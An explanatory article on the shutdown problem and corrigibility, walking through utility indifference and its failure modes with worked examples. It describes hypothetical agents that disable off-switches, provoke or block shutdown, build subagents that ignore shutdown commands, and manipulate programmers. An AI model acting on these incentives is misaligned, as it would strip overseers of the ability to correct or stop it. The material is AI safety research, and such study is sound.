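# Utility indifference and off-switch games as routes to corrigible AI agents, and where each fails

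## The shutdown problem and what a solution must do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the term "corrigibility" in *Corrigibility* to describe AI systems that accept correction. A corrigible agent ("agent" here means any system that chooses actions) tolerates or helps with people's efforts to change it or turn it off, and does not manipulate them. The shutdown problem is the narrower problem of designing a capable agent that shuts down on command and neither prevents nor causes the command.

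The shutdown problem arises when an agent can plan well enough to disable its shutdown code, guard the off button, talk the programmers out of pressing it, or build other machines that have no button. With ordinary software, someone who finds a bug can stop the program and fix it. Researchers have proposed two main formal remedies, utility indifference and the off-switch game, and both start from the same model of an agent.

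### Why almost any goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

In that model, an agent maximises expected utility. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For each available action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the largest total.

Suppose a robot's utility function gives 1 to any outcome in which it delivers a cup of coffee and 0 to all others, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.9. If it first disables the switch, and the detour leaves only a 2% chance of failure, its expected utility is 0.98. So it disables the switch, even though its utility function has no term for staying on. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016)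 quotes co-author Stuart Russell's summary of the argument: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

Omohundro (2008) had already made the point about a chess-playing robot, and Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains that an unplugged robot wins no games, so a utility function that counts wins puts a very low value on any future in which someone unplugs it. Similarly, if the programmers want to replace the agent's utility function with a better one, the agent judges that plan by its current function, which usually rates the replacement badly. Soares and his co-authors stress that this holds even if the agent knows its programmers meant to give it the other goal.

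The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means, survival among them, serve a wide range of ends. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves part of this thesis. In a simple example, an agent can end up permanently in any one of three states (shut down, in room A or in room B), and only the reward in that final state matters. Three different rewards can be assigned to these states in six ways, and four of the six put the highest reward on a room. With a hundred rooms, shutdown has the highest reward in only one of every 101 assignments. The paper proves a general result of this kind for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future in an environment with finitely many states. One of its illustrations keeps the movement rules of the video game Pac-Man but replaces the scoring with varying reward functions.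 For most of these functions, the best policy still avoids immediate death.

The theorem counts reward functions, though, and programmers do not draw reward functions out of a hat. Turner and colleagues concede as much: designers usually try to specify a good one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) goes further and objects that facts about most rearrangements of an agent's values reveal little about how that agent will behave. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, does suppose that desires are random, and derives biases only towards certain kinds of choice, such as those that leave less to chance and those that preserve the agent's present desires. (That last bias is bad news for anyone who hopes to correct a goal.)

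According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), survival is useful to the coffee robot only until the coffee arrives, and only a broader goal would make it useful for longer. An agent may also have several goals. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that staying on may serve one goal but conflict with another, such as respect for what people want, so the argument that agents will resist shutdown needs further assumptions about which goals an agent has and how it weighs them. He adds that a catastrophe, the situation in which shutdown matters most, would badly set back many goals.

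These objections weaken the forecast that a typical advanced system will resist shutdown, but the design problem rests on a much weaker assumption. If a utility function values continuing to run more than stopping, an agent that maximises it has a reason to interfere with the shutdown button, and people press that button when they suspect the function is wrong. Whether trained AI systems resemble such maximisers is a separate question.

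### What counts as corrigible

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they give four minimum conditions:

1. The agent at least tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as the shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the fault.
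4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even while it builds new systems or modifies itself.

Later writers have often worked with narrower requirements. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose version Thorstad restates, asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown, because he sees no harm in an agent that encourages people to stop it when its actions would lead to disaster.

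Soares and his co-authors argue against leaving the agent's goal alone and adding penalties for deceiving programmers or blocking the shutdown button. A penalty for deception doesn't remove the agent's reason to influence what the programmers believe, so the agent still has a reason to search for methods that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They regard the search itself as a fault, even if it finds nothing, because its success would harm the people who built the system. They argue that a good design should remove the incentive to resist, not merely obstruct resistance.

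### Three steps, two utility functions and five requirements

To see whether any utility function could do that, the 2015 paper reduces the situation to three steps. First the agent takes an action. Then the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally the agent takes a second action, which can be to shut down. The first action can change the probability of a press. For example, the agent might lock the door to the room with the button. The agent solves the problem backwards. It finds the best second action for each first action and observation, then picks the first action with the highest expected utility, given those later choices.

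The programmers start with two utility functions. The normal utility, U_N, is their first attempt to specify what they want from the agent. They include a shutdown button because U_N may contain mistakes. The shutdown utility, U_S, rewards the agent for shutting down safely after the button is pressed. Soares and his co-authors assume that the programmers have a satisfactory U_S, which they admit is unrealistic. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it dropped control of its heavy machinery at once, but an agent that first took down the structure would have to stay partly active for days.

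The task is to combine U_N and U_S into a single function U that satisfies five requirements, or desiderata:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down after a press.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise bring a press about.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
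5. In all other respects, the agent maximises U_N.

The fourth requirement covers subagents, the other systems an agent builds or starts, because an order to the original agent may never reach them. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, compare the possible result to a viral disease, with subagents creating further subagents after the original has shut down. The fifth requirement keeps the agent useful, since a machine that does nothing could satisfy the other four. A decade later, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) still evaluates its proposal against these five requirements. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a narrower problem, the "switch problem", which assumes a good U_S and requires only that the agent keep its button working and neither prevent nor cause a press.

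### Why a fixed reward for shutdown fails

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does, where U_S gives a fixed reward c for shutting down and a lower reward for anything else. This meets the first requirement for any value of c, because once the agent observes a press, it gets more reward from shutting down than from doing anything else.

The size of c matters one step earlier, when the agent chooses its first action. On its own, U_S expresses the same preferences for any c above the lower amount, because a utility function has no natural unit or zero point. But when U_S is combined with U_N, both must be on the same scale, so c determines how a shutdown compares with a normal day's work.

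Suppose the agent has three possible first actions. The default action is worth 10 according to U_N if no press follows, and it leaves a 50% chance of a press. Blocking the button costs a little effort, so that the unpressed case is worth 9, and it cuts the chance of a press to 10%. Provoking a press also lowers the unpressed value to 9, and raises the chance to 90%. The expected utilities are:

- default: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c = 5 + 0.5c
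- block: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c = 8.1 + 0.1c
- provoke: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × c = 0.9 + 0.9c

Blocking beats the default when 8.1 + 0.1c > 5 + 0.5c, or c < 7.75. Provoking beats the default when 0.9 + 0.9c > 5 + 0.5c, or c > 10.25.

| Reward c | Default | Block | Provoke | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 | block |
| 8 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 8.1 | default |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 | default |
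| 12 | 11.0 | 9.3 | 11.7 | provoke |

Soares and his co-authors prove the general statement. Their Theorem 1 shows that the agent prefers any action that lowers U_N and makes a press less likely to the default if the reward c is below some threshold. Theorem 2 shows the same for actions that lower U_N and make a press more likely, if c is above some threshold. Too small a reward therefore violates the second requirement, and too large a reward violates the third. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that these results follow directly from maximising expected utility and involve nothing peculiar to shutdown. An agent that expects more utility in one of two cases will give up some utility to make that case more likely.

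Crossing the upper threshold, which makes an agent too eager to shut down, can also be dangerous. The agent may have no access to its own shutdown button, and misbehaving is a dependable way to get the programmers to press it. Soares and his co-authors warn that such an agent might deliberately do harm for this reason. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) nevertheless proposes making shutdown the agent's only final goal, because shutdown is easier to define than most goals. The designers put barriers in the way of shutdown and remove them once the agent has finished useful work for people. The proposal depends on these barriers, because an agent that finds a quicker way round them has no reason to do the work.

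The programmers could aim between the two thresholds, which are 7.75 and 10.25 in the example, but this window narrows as the agent's penalty for manipulation falls. Call the penalty k, so that blocking and provoking each leave the unpressed case worth 10 − k. Blocking moves 40 percentage points of probability from the pressed case to the unpressed one, a gain of 0.4 × (10 − c). The agent incurs the penalty only if no press follows, which has a probability of 0.9 after blocking, so it blocks when c is below 10 − 2.25k. Provoking gains 0.4 × (c − 10), and the probability of the penalty is only 0.1, so the agent provokes when c is above 10 + 0.25k. Setting k to 1 gives the thresholds in the example. With k at 0.1, the window runs from 9.775 to 10.025, and as k approaches 0, it narrows to exactly 10.

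This shift in the margin is awkward because a more capable agent will presumably find manipulation easier. It will also have many manipulative actions to choose from, each with its own thresholds, and the programmers must satisfy the tightest of them. A reward of exactly 10 equals the most utility that U_N offers when the button is not pressed, and Soares et al. point out that in this simple model, this reward does remove the incentive to steer toward either outcome.

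However, the programmers choose the shutdown reward when they build the agent, and they may not know then how much utility it will be able to expect. Even a perfect figure goes out of date when the agent's prospects change. Soares and his co-authors give the example of an agent that wins the lottery. If the default action is now worth 20 and the two manipulative ones 19, with the probabilities as before, the window moves up to between 17.75 and 20.25. With the old reward of 10, the default has an expected utility of 15 and blocking has 18.1, so an agent that was safe before now blocks its button. If the values instead fall to 4 and 3, the window drops to between 1.75 and 4.25. The old reward is then far too high, and the agent provokes a press because doing so has an expected utility of 9.3, compared with 7 for the default.

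A better reward function may not fix the scheme either. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalises the negative result and finds that no single reward function whose discounted sum an agent maximises can satisfy all five requirements across a class of environments. The class includes environments in which the agent can switch itself off and can also tamper with its reward by permanently replacing it with a constant more than twice as large as anything it could otherwise earn. The theorem is therefore partly about reward tampering, which the three-step model leaves out, and it does not rule out a reward function that satisfies all five requirements in a particular environment.

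Utility indifference, Armstrong's response to the dilemma, keeps the button and both utility functions but gives up the fixed reward. A correction term adjusts the reward for each first action so that the pressed and unpressed cases always have the same expected utility, which leaves the agent with no incentive to cause or prevent a press. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead change what the agent infers from a press. The robot in their off-switch game tries to maximise the human's utility without knowing exactly what that is, so when a reasonably rational human reaches for the switch, the robot has evidence that its plan was bad.

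## How utility indifference works

Utility indifference is five years older than the three-step model. In the technical report *Utility indifference* (2010), Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute imagines a person holding a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint that it is defecting, or turning against people. An AI that knows about the detonator will try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before defecting, which adds only a little difficulty for a very capable AI. Armstrong proposes making the AI value an explosion exactly as much as successful defection. If it then decides to defect, it will probably leave the explosives alone, because each extra step in a plan adds a chance of failure.

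His blog post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* gives failure rates for this choice. Without an explosion, defection fails 1% of the time if the AI ignores the person with the detonator, and 2% of the time if it first takes control of that person. Suppose that successful defection is worth 100 to the AI, that failure and explosion are worth 0, and that the explosives go off 99% of the time when the person presses the detonator. Taking control is worth 0.98 × 100 = 98, while ignoring the person is worth only 0.99 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.99, so the AI takes control. If an explosion is also worth 100, ignoring the person is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99, which is more than the 98 from taking control. The AI then ignores the person, and the explosives will almost certainly destroy it.

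This protects only the one device. A commenter on the post pointed out that the AI would still avoid alarming the person, who might have other ways to stop it, such as calling the power plant. So the AI would seem cooperative until it could survive everything else people might try. Armstrong replied that indifference might still gain some time, and he conceded that the explosives weren't an ideal example.

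### Matching worlds with the same history

To set the two values equal by hand, the designers would have to know how much utility the AI gets from defection. Armstrong remarks that if they knew that, they would set it to zero or minus infinity and would not need explosives. He therefore wants a method that works on a utility function too complicated for people to understand, as long as they can read and change it.

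Several readers of the blog post thought this proviso assumed that the hard part was already solved, since an AI's preferences may be spread throughout its program rather than stored in a separate piece of code. Armstrong answered that his method requires knowing what the utility function is, but not what outcomes it will lead to. That is a fair reply to the charge that the method is pointless, but it does not help with an AI that has no separate utility function to edit.

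The method begins with a random event X. If X = 1, which has a probability p that the designers make very high, the explosives go off. If X = 0, the AI keeps running. The designers want the AI to be indifferent between the two outcomes.

Armstrong's first idea was to take the average utility of all possible worlds with X = 0, take the average for X = 1, and add the difference to every world with X = 1. Nick Bostrom found the flaw. Suppose there are four equally likely worlds, two for each result of X, and the AI will learn before X happens which of two histories it is in:

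| World | Original utility | One correction for all worlds | A correction for each history |
|---|---|---|---|
| History A, X = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| History A, X = 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| History B, X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| History B, X = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The averages are 1 for X = 0 and 0 for X = 1, so the first method adds 1 to both worlds with X = 1. This makes the AI indifferent at the start. But if it then learns that it is in history A, it expects 2 from X = 0 and 1 from X = 1, so it has a reason to interfere with the explosives.

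The solution is to group together worlds that have the same history up to X and to correct each group separately, as in the last column. Call one such group E. Let E0 be the worlds in it where X = 0 and E1 those where X = 1, and let U(E0) and U(E1) be their average utilities, weighted by probability. The new utility function v then equals the old function u in every world where X = 0 or where X never takes place. In the worlds of E1 it is

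v = u − U(E1) + U(E0).

The average of v over E1 is U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0), which is U(E0). Because the worlds in a group do not differ until X happens, anything the AI learns beforehand either rules out the whole group or leaves it intact, so no earlier observation can make the average of v differ between E1 and E0. Armstrong concludes that the AI makes the same decisions before X whatever the value of p. The correction also adds the same amount to the utility of every world in E1, so the AI still ranks those worlds in the same order.

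### Why X should be a quantum measurement

Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement for X, or possibly a coin toss in a chaotic environment, partly because p should stay constant. A capable AI might work out the result of an ordinary coin toss in advance, and the toss would then no longer be random to the AI.

The second reason is a division by zero. U(E0) is the total probability-weighted utility of the worlds in E0, divided by their total probability. If the AI becomes certain that X will be 1, both quantities are zero, and the correction contains 0/0. The AI's behavior then depends on how the programmers' code handles 0/0, so they also shouldn't make the explosion certain from the start. They can set p close enough to 1 that the difference doesn't matter in practice, as long as X = 0 remains possible.

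In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) gives a less violent version. A shutdown button sends a signal along a wire, and a random event somewhere along it either lets the signal through or, very rarely, blocks it. The designers have to define only that event for the AI, not the much vaguer idea of somebody pushing the button.

People can't sort all possible worlds into groups, so the AI would have to do it, which Armstrong calls potentially dangerous. He suggests a check for people who have a cruder version of the utility function that they can understand. They can compare the averages for X = 1 and X = 0 across any set of histories they can tell apart, and the two should match. He also expects an AI to keep the correction when it rewrites itself, unless keeping it becomes a disadvantage (for example, because another agent has sworn to blow up AIs that have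 it), but he says this is not guaranteed.

### The correction term

Soares and colleagues, with Armstrong as one of the co-authors, adapted the idea to the three-step model. Write a1 for the agent's first action, o for its observation of whether anyone pressed the button, and a2 for its second action. The combined utility function is

- U(a1, o, a2) = U_N(a1, o, a2) if nobody pressed the button
- U(a1, o, a2) = U_S(a1, o, a2) + f(a1) if somebody did.

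The correction term f(a1) replaces the tuning of the fixed reward. It has to make the two cases equal in expectation for each first action:

E[U_N | no press; a1] = E[U_S + f(a1) | press; a1].

The left side is the average of U_N over the cases in which the agent takes a1 and no press follows. On the right, f(a1) is a single number once a1 is settled, so it can come out of the average. Rearranging gives

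f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1].

The first part is a bonus that gives the agent, after a press, the utility it would have expected without one, so it has nothing to gain by preventing the press. The second part is a penalty that subtracts whatever utility the agent expects from U_S, so it has nothing to gain by causing the press either. Without the penalty, the agent would prefer a press to normal work whenever U_S had a positive value.

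These are the same two adjustments as in the 2010 formula, with the first action in place of the shared history. The 2010 formula balances the two results of a random event that the AI cannot influence, but f balances a press against no press, and the agent's first action can change how likely a press is and when it comes. The agent can therefore manage the news by arranging for a press after bad outcomes.

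The definition looks circular. To calculate f(a1), one must know which second action the agent will take. The agent picks its second action to maximise U, and U contains f. But f(a1) depends only on the first action, so after a press it adds the same number to the value of every possible second action and cannot change which one is best. The calculation can therefore go in order:

1. Find the best second action after a press, using U_S alone.
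2. Find the best second action without a press, using U_N alone.
3. Take the two averages for the given a1.
4. Subtract the average of U_S after a press from the average of U_N without one to get f(a1).

Over a longer series of actions and observations, the agent would need a separate bonus and penalty for every partial history.

### Before and after the press

The first result, Theorem 3 of the 2015 paper, follows from step 1 alone. An agent that observes a press chooses its second action exactly as an agent with utility function U_S would. If U_S rewards safe shutdown, the agent shuts down.

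The second result concerns the first action. Let q be the probability of a press after a1. The expected utility of a1 is then

E[U; a1] = (1 − q) × E[U_N | no press; a1] + q × (E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1)).

Substituting the definition of f into the last bracket cancels the two U_S terms and leaves E[U_N | no press; a1]. The pressed and unpressed cases now have the same value, and q and 1 − q add up to 1, so

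E[U; a1] = E[U_N | no press; a1].

The probability of a press no longer appears in the expression, so the agent prefers whichever first action has the higher value under U_N when no press comes (Theorem 4). It will not accept any loss in that value to make a press more or less likely. Theorem 5 restates this in terms of belief. The agent chooses its first action exactly as if it maximised U_N and believed that nobody would press the button. If nobody does, it goes on maximising U_N.

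The averages are defined only if the button could be either pressed or left unpressed after a1. If an action made a press certain, there would be no unpressed cases to average, and the 0/0 problem from the 2010 report would return.

Adding f to the earlier example removes the dilemma over how large to make the reward for shutdown. In that example, leaving the button unpressed was worth 10 if the agent took the default action and 9 if it tried to block or provoke a press. The agent blocked the button when the reward for shutdown was 5 and provoked a press when it was 12.

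| First action | f if the reward is 5 | f if the reward is 12 | Value after a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 5 | −2 | 10 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 |
| Block | 4 | −3 | 9 | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 9 = 9 |
| Provoke | 4 | −3 | 9 | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 9 = 9 |

Both manipulations score 9 and the default scores 10, whichever reward the programmers chose. The correction also adjusts when the agent's circumstances change. If the agent wins the lottery and the unpressed values rise to 20 and 19, f rises by 10 for each action, and the default still scores higher, 20 to 19. A smaller penalty for manipulation is no longer dangerous in itself, because the default's lead is exactly the size of the penalty.

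The default does need some advantage, though. If blocking didn't change the agent's utility, the agent would have no preference between the two. If blocking raised the unpressed value to 10.5, the agent would block for the extra half unit, regardless of the effect on the button. Armstrong makes the same point about his signal on a wire, warning that an indifferent AI might dismantle the button for raw materials. He concludes that designers must combine indifference with more active measures.

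### Changing values instead of beliefs

Utility indifference makes the agent act as though nobody will press the button. Before he thought of indifference, Armstrong had heard the seemingly simpler suggestion of making the agent believe this. He rejects it because "the button will never be pressed" is a complicated idea to define in basic terms, and because nobody can predict what a false belief will do to a potential superintelligence.

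His post *Utility vs Probability* explains why the two methods produce the same choices. Suppose the agent cannot affect X and is comparing two actions. The advantage of one over the other is the difference in their utilities if X happens, times the probability of X, plus the difference if X doesn't happen, times the probability that it doesn't. Doubling all utilities in the worlds with X therefore has the same effect on the agent's choices as doubling the odds of X. Multiplying those utilities by zero has the same effect as making the agent certain that X won't happen. For example, a bet that gains 1 without X and loses 100 with X has an expected value of −49.5 if the chance of X is one half. With the utilities for X multiplied by zero, the expected value is +0.5, and the agent takes the bet.

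When the agent can affect X, multiplication is not enough. The designers must also add a constant to the utility of worlds with X, so that expected utility is the same with and without X. This constant depends on the agent's own probabilities, so the designers cannot work it out from outside, although they could when multiplication was enough.

One commenter objected to Armstrong that if changing the utilities and changing the beliefs lead to the same behaviour in every case, one can hardly be safe and the other dangerous. Armstrong could not name a case where they differed, but suggested that altering one probability means keeping many related ones consistent. The commenter seems to be right about choices made before X, because the bad bet is just as bad whether the agent takes it out of false belief or out of indifference.

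After a press, an agent that had given it zero probability would face an event it considered impossible, which the ordinary rule for updating beliefs doesn't cover. The indifferent agent knew that a press might come, and U_S determines what it does next. In the discussion of his first post, Armstrong made a similar argument about an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The designers could send the oracle's answers through a channel that has a minute chance of erasing them, and make the oracle indifferent to whether anyone reads them. If they instead made it believe that its answers would never be read, then each time someone read one, the oracle would learn that an event it considered impossible had occurred.

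### Three uses of indifference

The shutdown agent ignores the button press beforehand and changes its goal afterwards. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, treat these as separate aims, add a third, and illustrate all three with a robot that works at a concert. The robot gives wristbands at the door to people old enough to drink, and later serves drinks at the bar.

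Half the visitors are adults, and a visitor's apparent age is right two times out of three. The robot loses 1 point if it asks for identification. A human checks 1% of visitors at random, corrects any mistake and fines the robot 1 point for it. At the bar, the robot earns 1 point for serving a drink to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one. The robot gives everybody a wristband because it can then expect 0.99 points per visitor, compared with about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look adult.

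The first aim is to make a reward depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to manipulate that event. Here, the reward for serving a drink should depend on whether the visitor has a wristband, but the robot should have no reason to hand out extra wristbands. Armstrong and O'Rourke do this by basing the reward on a counterfactual event, such as whether the visitor would have had a wristband if the robot had always asked for identification.

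The second aim, effective disbelief, is to make an agent behave as if some event could never happen. Let Z be an event whose probability the agent cannot change, and replace the reward R with a constant c whenever Z happens. The expected reward is then

c × P(Z) + P(not Z) × (expected R given not Z).

The agent cannot change P(Z), so it can improve only the last bracket, which is what an agent certain that Z won't happen would maximise. This is their Theorem 13, which shows that indifference and disbelief are exactly equivalent for events the agent cannot influence. At the concert, Z is the event that no human checks, so the robot acts as if a human will check everyone. On that assumption, an undeserved wristband cannot lead to a sale, because the human would remove it. For a visitor who looks too young, giving a wristband carries a two-in-three chance of a fine and withholding it only a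 one-in-three chance, so the robot withholds it.

The third aim is a seamless transition from one reward function to another. The agent should maximise R up to some moment and R′ after it, without preparing for the change or resisting it. At the changeover it receives a corrective reward, equal to the most it could still have expected from R minus what it now expects from R′. Like f, this combines a bonus for the goal the agent gives up with a penalty for the goal it takes on. If the concert robot changes from its door reward to its bar reward, the correction cancels everything it could gain at the bar from extra wristbands. The robot therefore hands out wristbands honestly and then serves whoever has one. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the calculation must use the agent's own model of the world, even if that model is wrong.

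The 2015 shutdown agent combines the second and third aims, with U_N as the first goal and U_S as the second. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong had already used the same kind of correction to let programmers replace any goal with another, provided the utilities are bounded. The correction can make an agent miss gains it could have had. Suppose an agent can add 3 units to its present goal now or 5 units later, but knows that its goal will have changed by then. It plans as if the change will never come, so it waits for the 5, but after the change it no longer wants them and has gained neither the 3 nor the 5. Armstrong regards such behaviour as a necessary part of indifference, though possibly an undesirable one.

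A correction can also be zero. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* considers interruptions that change what an agent does but not its reward. The agent needs compensation only if the interruption alters its estimate of future reward. Q-learning, a standard method by which agents learn from experience, values each action on the assumption that the agent will choose the best action next. Forcing a different action doesn't change that estimate, so a Q-learning agent needs no compensation. The related method Sarsa uses the action that actually comes next, so an interruption distorts what the agent learns. Armstrong and O'Rourke correct for this by adding back the difference in estimated value between the action the agent would have taken and the one it took, scaled by the agent's learning rate and its discount on future rewards.

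They also identify a weakness in the corrective reward for changing goals. Because it balances exactly, the agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting it, and so has no reason to keep it. They suggest cancelling slightly less than the full value of R′, which should make the correction more stable and probably won't change the agent's behaviour.

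## Where utility indifference fails

An agent with the correction term f values each first action at E[U_N | no press; a1], the average normal utility over the cases in which nobody presses the button. Most of the method's failures arise because this value leaves out everything that happens after a press, and because the agent can sometimes choose which cases end in a press.

### Machines that ignore the button

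Soares and colleagues imagine an agent at the start of a construction project, where it will write the software that controls all the heavy machinery. It could write the software so that the machines halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but this takes a little extra time and computing power.

Suppose plan A leaves out the halting code. It is worth 10 under U_N, but if someone presses the shutdown button, the machines keep working, and that outcome is worth −1000 under U_S. Plan B includes the code, which lowers its value under U_N to 9.99. If someone presses the button, everything stops, and that outcome is worth 1 under U_S.

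| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses | 10 | 9.99 |
| U_S after a press | −1000 | 1 |
| Correction f | 10 − (−1000) = 1010 | 9.99 − 1 = 8.99 |
| Total after a press | 10 | 9.99 |

The agent picks plan A, whatever the chance of a press, and gains a hundredth of a unit. If runaway machines had a value of minus one million under U_S, f would grow to 1,000,010 and the total would still be 10. In general, the agent prefers whichever action has the higher value under U_N, however small its lead and however much worse it is under U_S (Theorem 6 of the 2015 paper). When the press comes, the agent shuts itself down because that is the best option left under U_S, but the machines keep running.

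The penalty inside f causes this by subtracting the utility the agent expects under U_S. If a plan makes shutdown go worse, the agent loses utility under U_S and gets exactly the same amount back through f. Arbital's lesson is "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

Leaving out the penalty would make the agent care about safe shutdown again, but it would also make the agent care again whether the button is pressed. After a press, plan A would be worth −1000 + 10 = −990, and plan B would be worth 1 + 9.99 = 10.99. The agent would choose plan B unless a press was extremely unlikely. But with plan B it would be one unit better off after a press than without one, so it would have a reason to get somebody to press the button.

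According to Arbital, designers have two bad options when a task is long enough for the value of f to change along the way. If the agent judges the future by its present f, it disapproves of its later self, which will use a different f. If it takes the later corrections into account, anything that harms a future shutdown also raises f by a matching amount, so the agent behaves as if U_S did not exist. If such an agent rewrites its own code, it has no reason to copy its shutdown function into the new version.

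A cleverer correction term would not be enough to solve this, because two of the five requirements conflict in the construction project. The fifth requires the agent to maximise U_N otherwise. Read strictly, this means that before a press it must act exactly as a U_N maximiser would, and so choose plan A. The fourth, that the agent build only machines that obey shutdown commands, requires plan B. The two conflict whenever making the machines obedient lowers U_N, even slightly.

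The designers could relax the fifth requirement and let the agent give up some normal utility to keep its machines obedient. Soares and colleagues reject the idea that it should do so "at all costs", since an agent with that instruction might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Giving up a hundredth of a unit seems reasonable, but giving up half the value of the project perhaps does not. Setting any limit requires weighing U_N against U_S on a common scale, which is the same problem that made the fixed reward for shutdown hard to set. The fourth requirement, which concerns new agents, also remains difficult. *Corrigibility Transformation* offers a construction that satisfies the other four directly but needs an extension to meet this one.

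### Managing the news

In the earlier example with blocking and provoking, the agent could change how often the button was pressed, but each action had a fixed value when it wasn't. Soares and colleagues give an example where the agent can also decide which cases end in a press. Someone is about to toss a coin, and U_N gives 10 for heads and 0 for tails. The agent can watch, or it can build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

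1. If the agent watches, a press has nothing to do with the coin. Half of the unpressed cases are heads, so their average value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.
2. If the agent builds the arm, every toss that lands tails ends in a press. The unpressed cases are now all heads, and their average value is 10.
3. The correction term raises the pressed case to the same average. With the arm in place, the agent therefore counts 10 after tails as well.
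4. The arm scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 and watching scores 5, so the agent builds the arm.

The coin still lands tails half the time, but the agent would give up almost 5 units for the arm. This technically satisfies Theorem 4, though it looks like a breach of the theorem's guarantee that the agent will not give up anything to make a press more or less likely. The agent gives up the units to raise the average over the unpressed cases, which it does by moving the bad cases out of that average.

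Even if the coin landed heads only once in a million tosses, the arm would still lift the score to 10, and the agent would prefer this gamble to a certain 9. Soares and his co-authors conclude that such an agent might take wild gambles and have itself shut down in all but the best outcomes.

The agent may not need to build anything, because people who press the button when something goes wrong have the same effect as the arm. The more reliably they respond to damage, the less the damage counts in the agent's evaluation. Suppose a risky plan succeeds one time in ten and is then worth 20 under U_N. Otherwise it causes visible damage, worth −100, and the programmers always press the button. The plan's true average value is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × (−100) = −88. But the programmers leave the button alone only when the plan has succeeded, so the agent values the plan at 20 and prefers it to a safe plan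 worth 10.

The agent can also have an incentive to prevent a press. If someone has already fitted an arm that presses the button on heads, the unpressed cases are all tails, and the agent gains by removing the arm. This is harmless with a coin, but U_N may be wrong, and an outcome that it rates very highly may be one that alarms people. Soares and colleagues point out that if the programmers would shut the agent down on seeing such an outcome, the agent has an incentive to modify them so that they no longer would. An agent that cannot reach its own button might also commit itself to destructive acts after any disappointment, so that someone else presses the button. The formula was meant to satisfy the second and third requirements, which forbid incentives to prevent or cause a press, but it violates both.

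Soares and his co-authors compare this behaviour with evidential decision theory, which ranks each action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. They quote the philosopher David Lewis's criticism that the theory promotes "an irrational policy of managing the news". Once the arm exists, learning that nobody pressed the button is good news because it suggests the coin landed heads, but the arm does not make heads any more likely. The resemblance is only partial. An evidential agent that maximised U_N alone would have no reason to build the arm, because deciding to build it is no evidence about the coin. The problem arises only because the formula averages over the cases where the button is not pressed.

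Other formulas that do this have the same fault. Arbital considers an agent that gives the case where the button is pressed a fixed weight of 25% and the case where it isn't 75%, whatever the real chance of a press. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent seizes the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. It then acts as though the chance of a strike had dropped to 25%. Similarly, it could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as though it had a 75% chance of winning.

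None of the five requirements calls for this behaviour, so here the formula alone is at fault. Soares and his co-authors think this may be fixable if the agent considers what would happen if nobody pressed the button, instead of considering only the cases in which nobody does. They expect the construction problem to be harder to fix, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method.

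### No preparation for a press

Even an agent that cannot cause its shutdown button to be pressed will act as if nobody will press it. Suppose it can choose between two chemical processes. The faster one is worth 10.1, but stopping it halfway leaves a tank of unstable material. The slower one is worth 10, and people can stop it safely at any time. The agent runs the faster process, even if it correctly puts the chance of a press at 30%. It has no false belief to correct, and better information about the programmers' intentions would not change its choice.

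In *Human Control* (2023), Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt treat the construction problem as a case of this wider one. They write that utility-indifferent agents do not prepare for a possible shutdown instruction, and may therefore build subagents that ignore it. The method works only if the agent's preferred first action leaves it able to obey, and nothing in the formula steers it towards actions that do.

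Designers can forbid an agent to cause or prevent a press without accepting this, because an agent can be indifferent to whether the button is pressed and still care what happens afterward. The correction term f removes both concerns, and later proposals such as causal indifference are attempts to separate them. How much normal utility an agent should give up to prepare for shutdown is again the designers' decision, but f sets the amount at zero.

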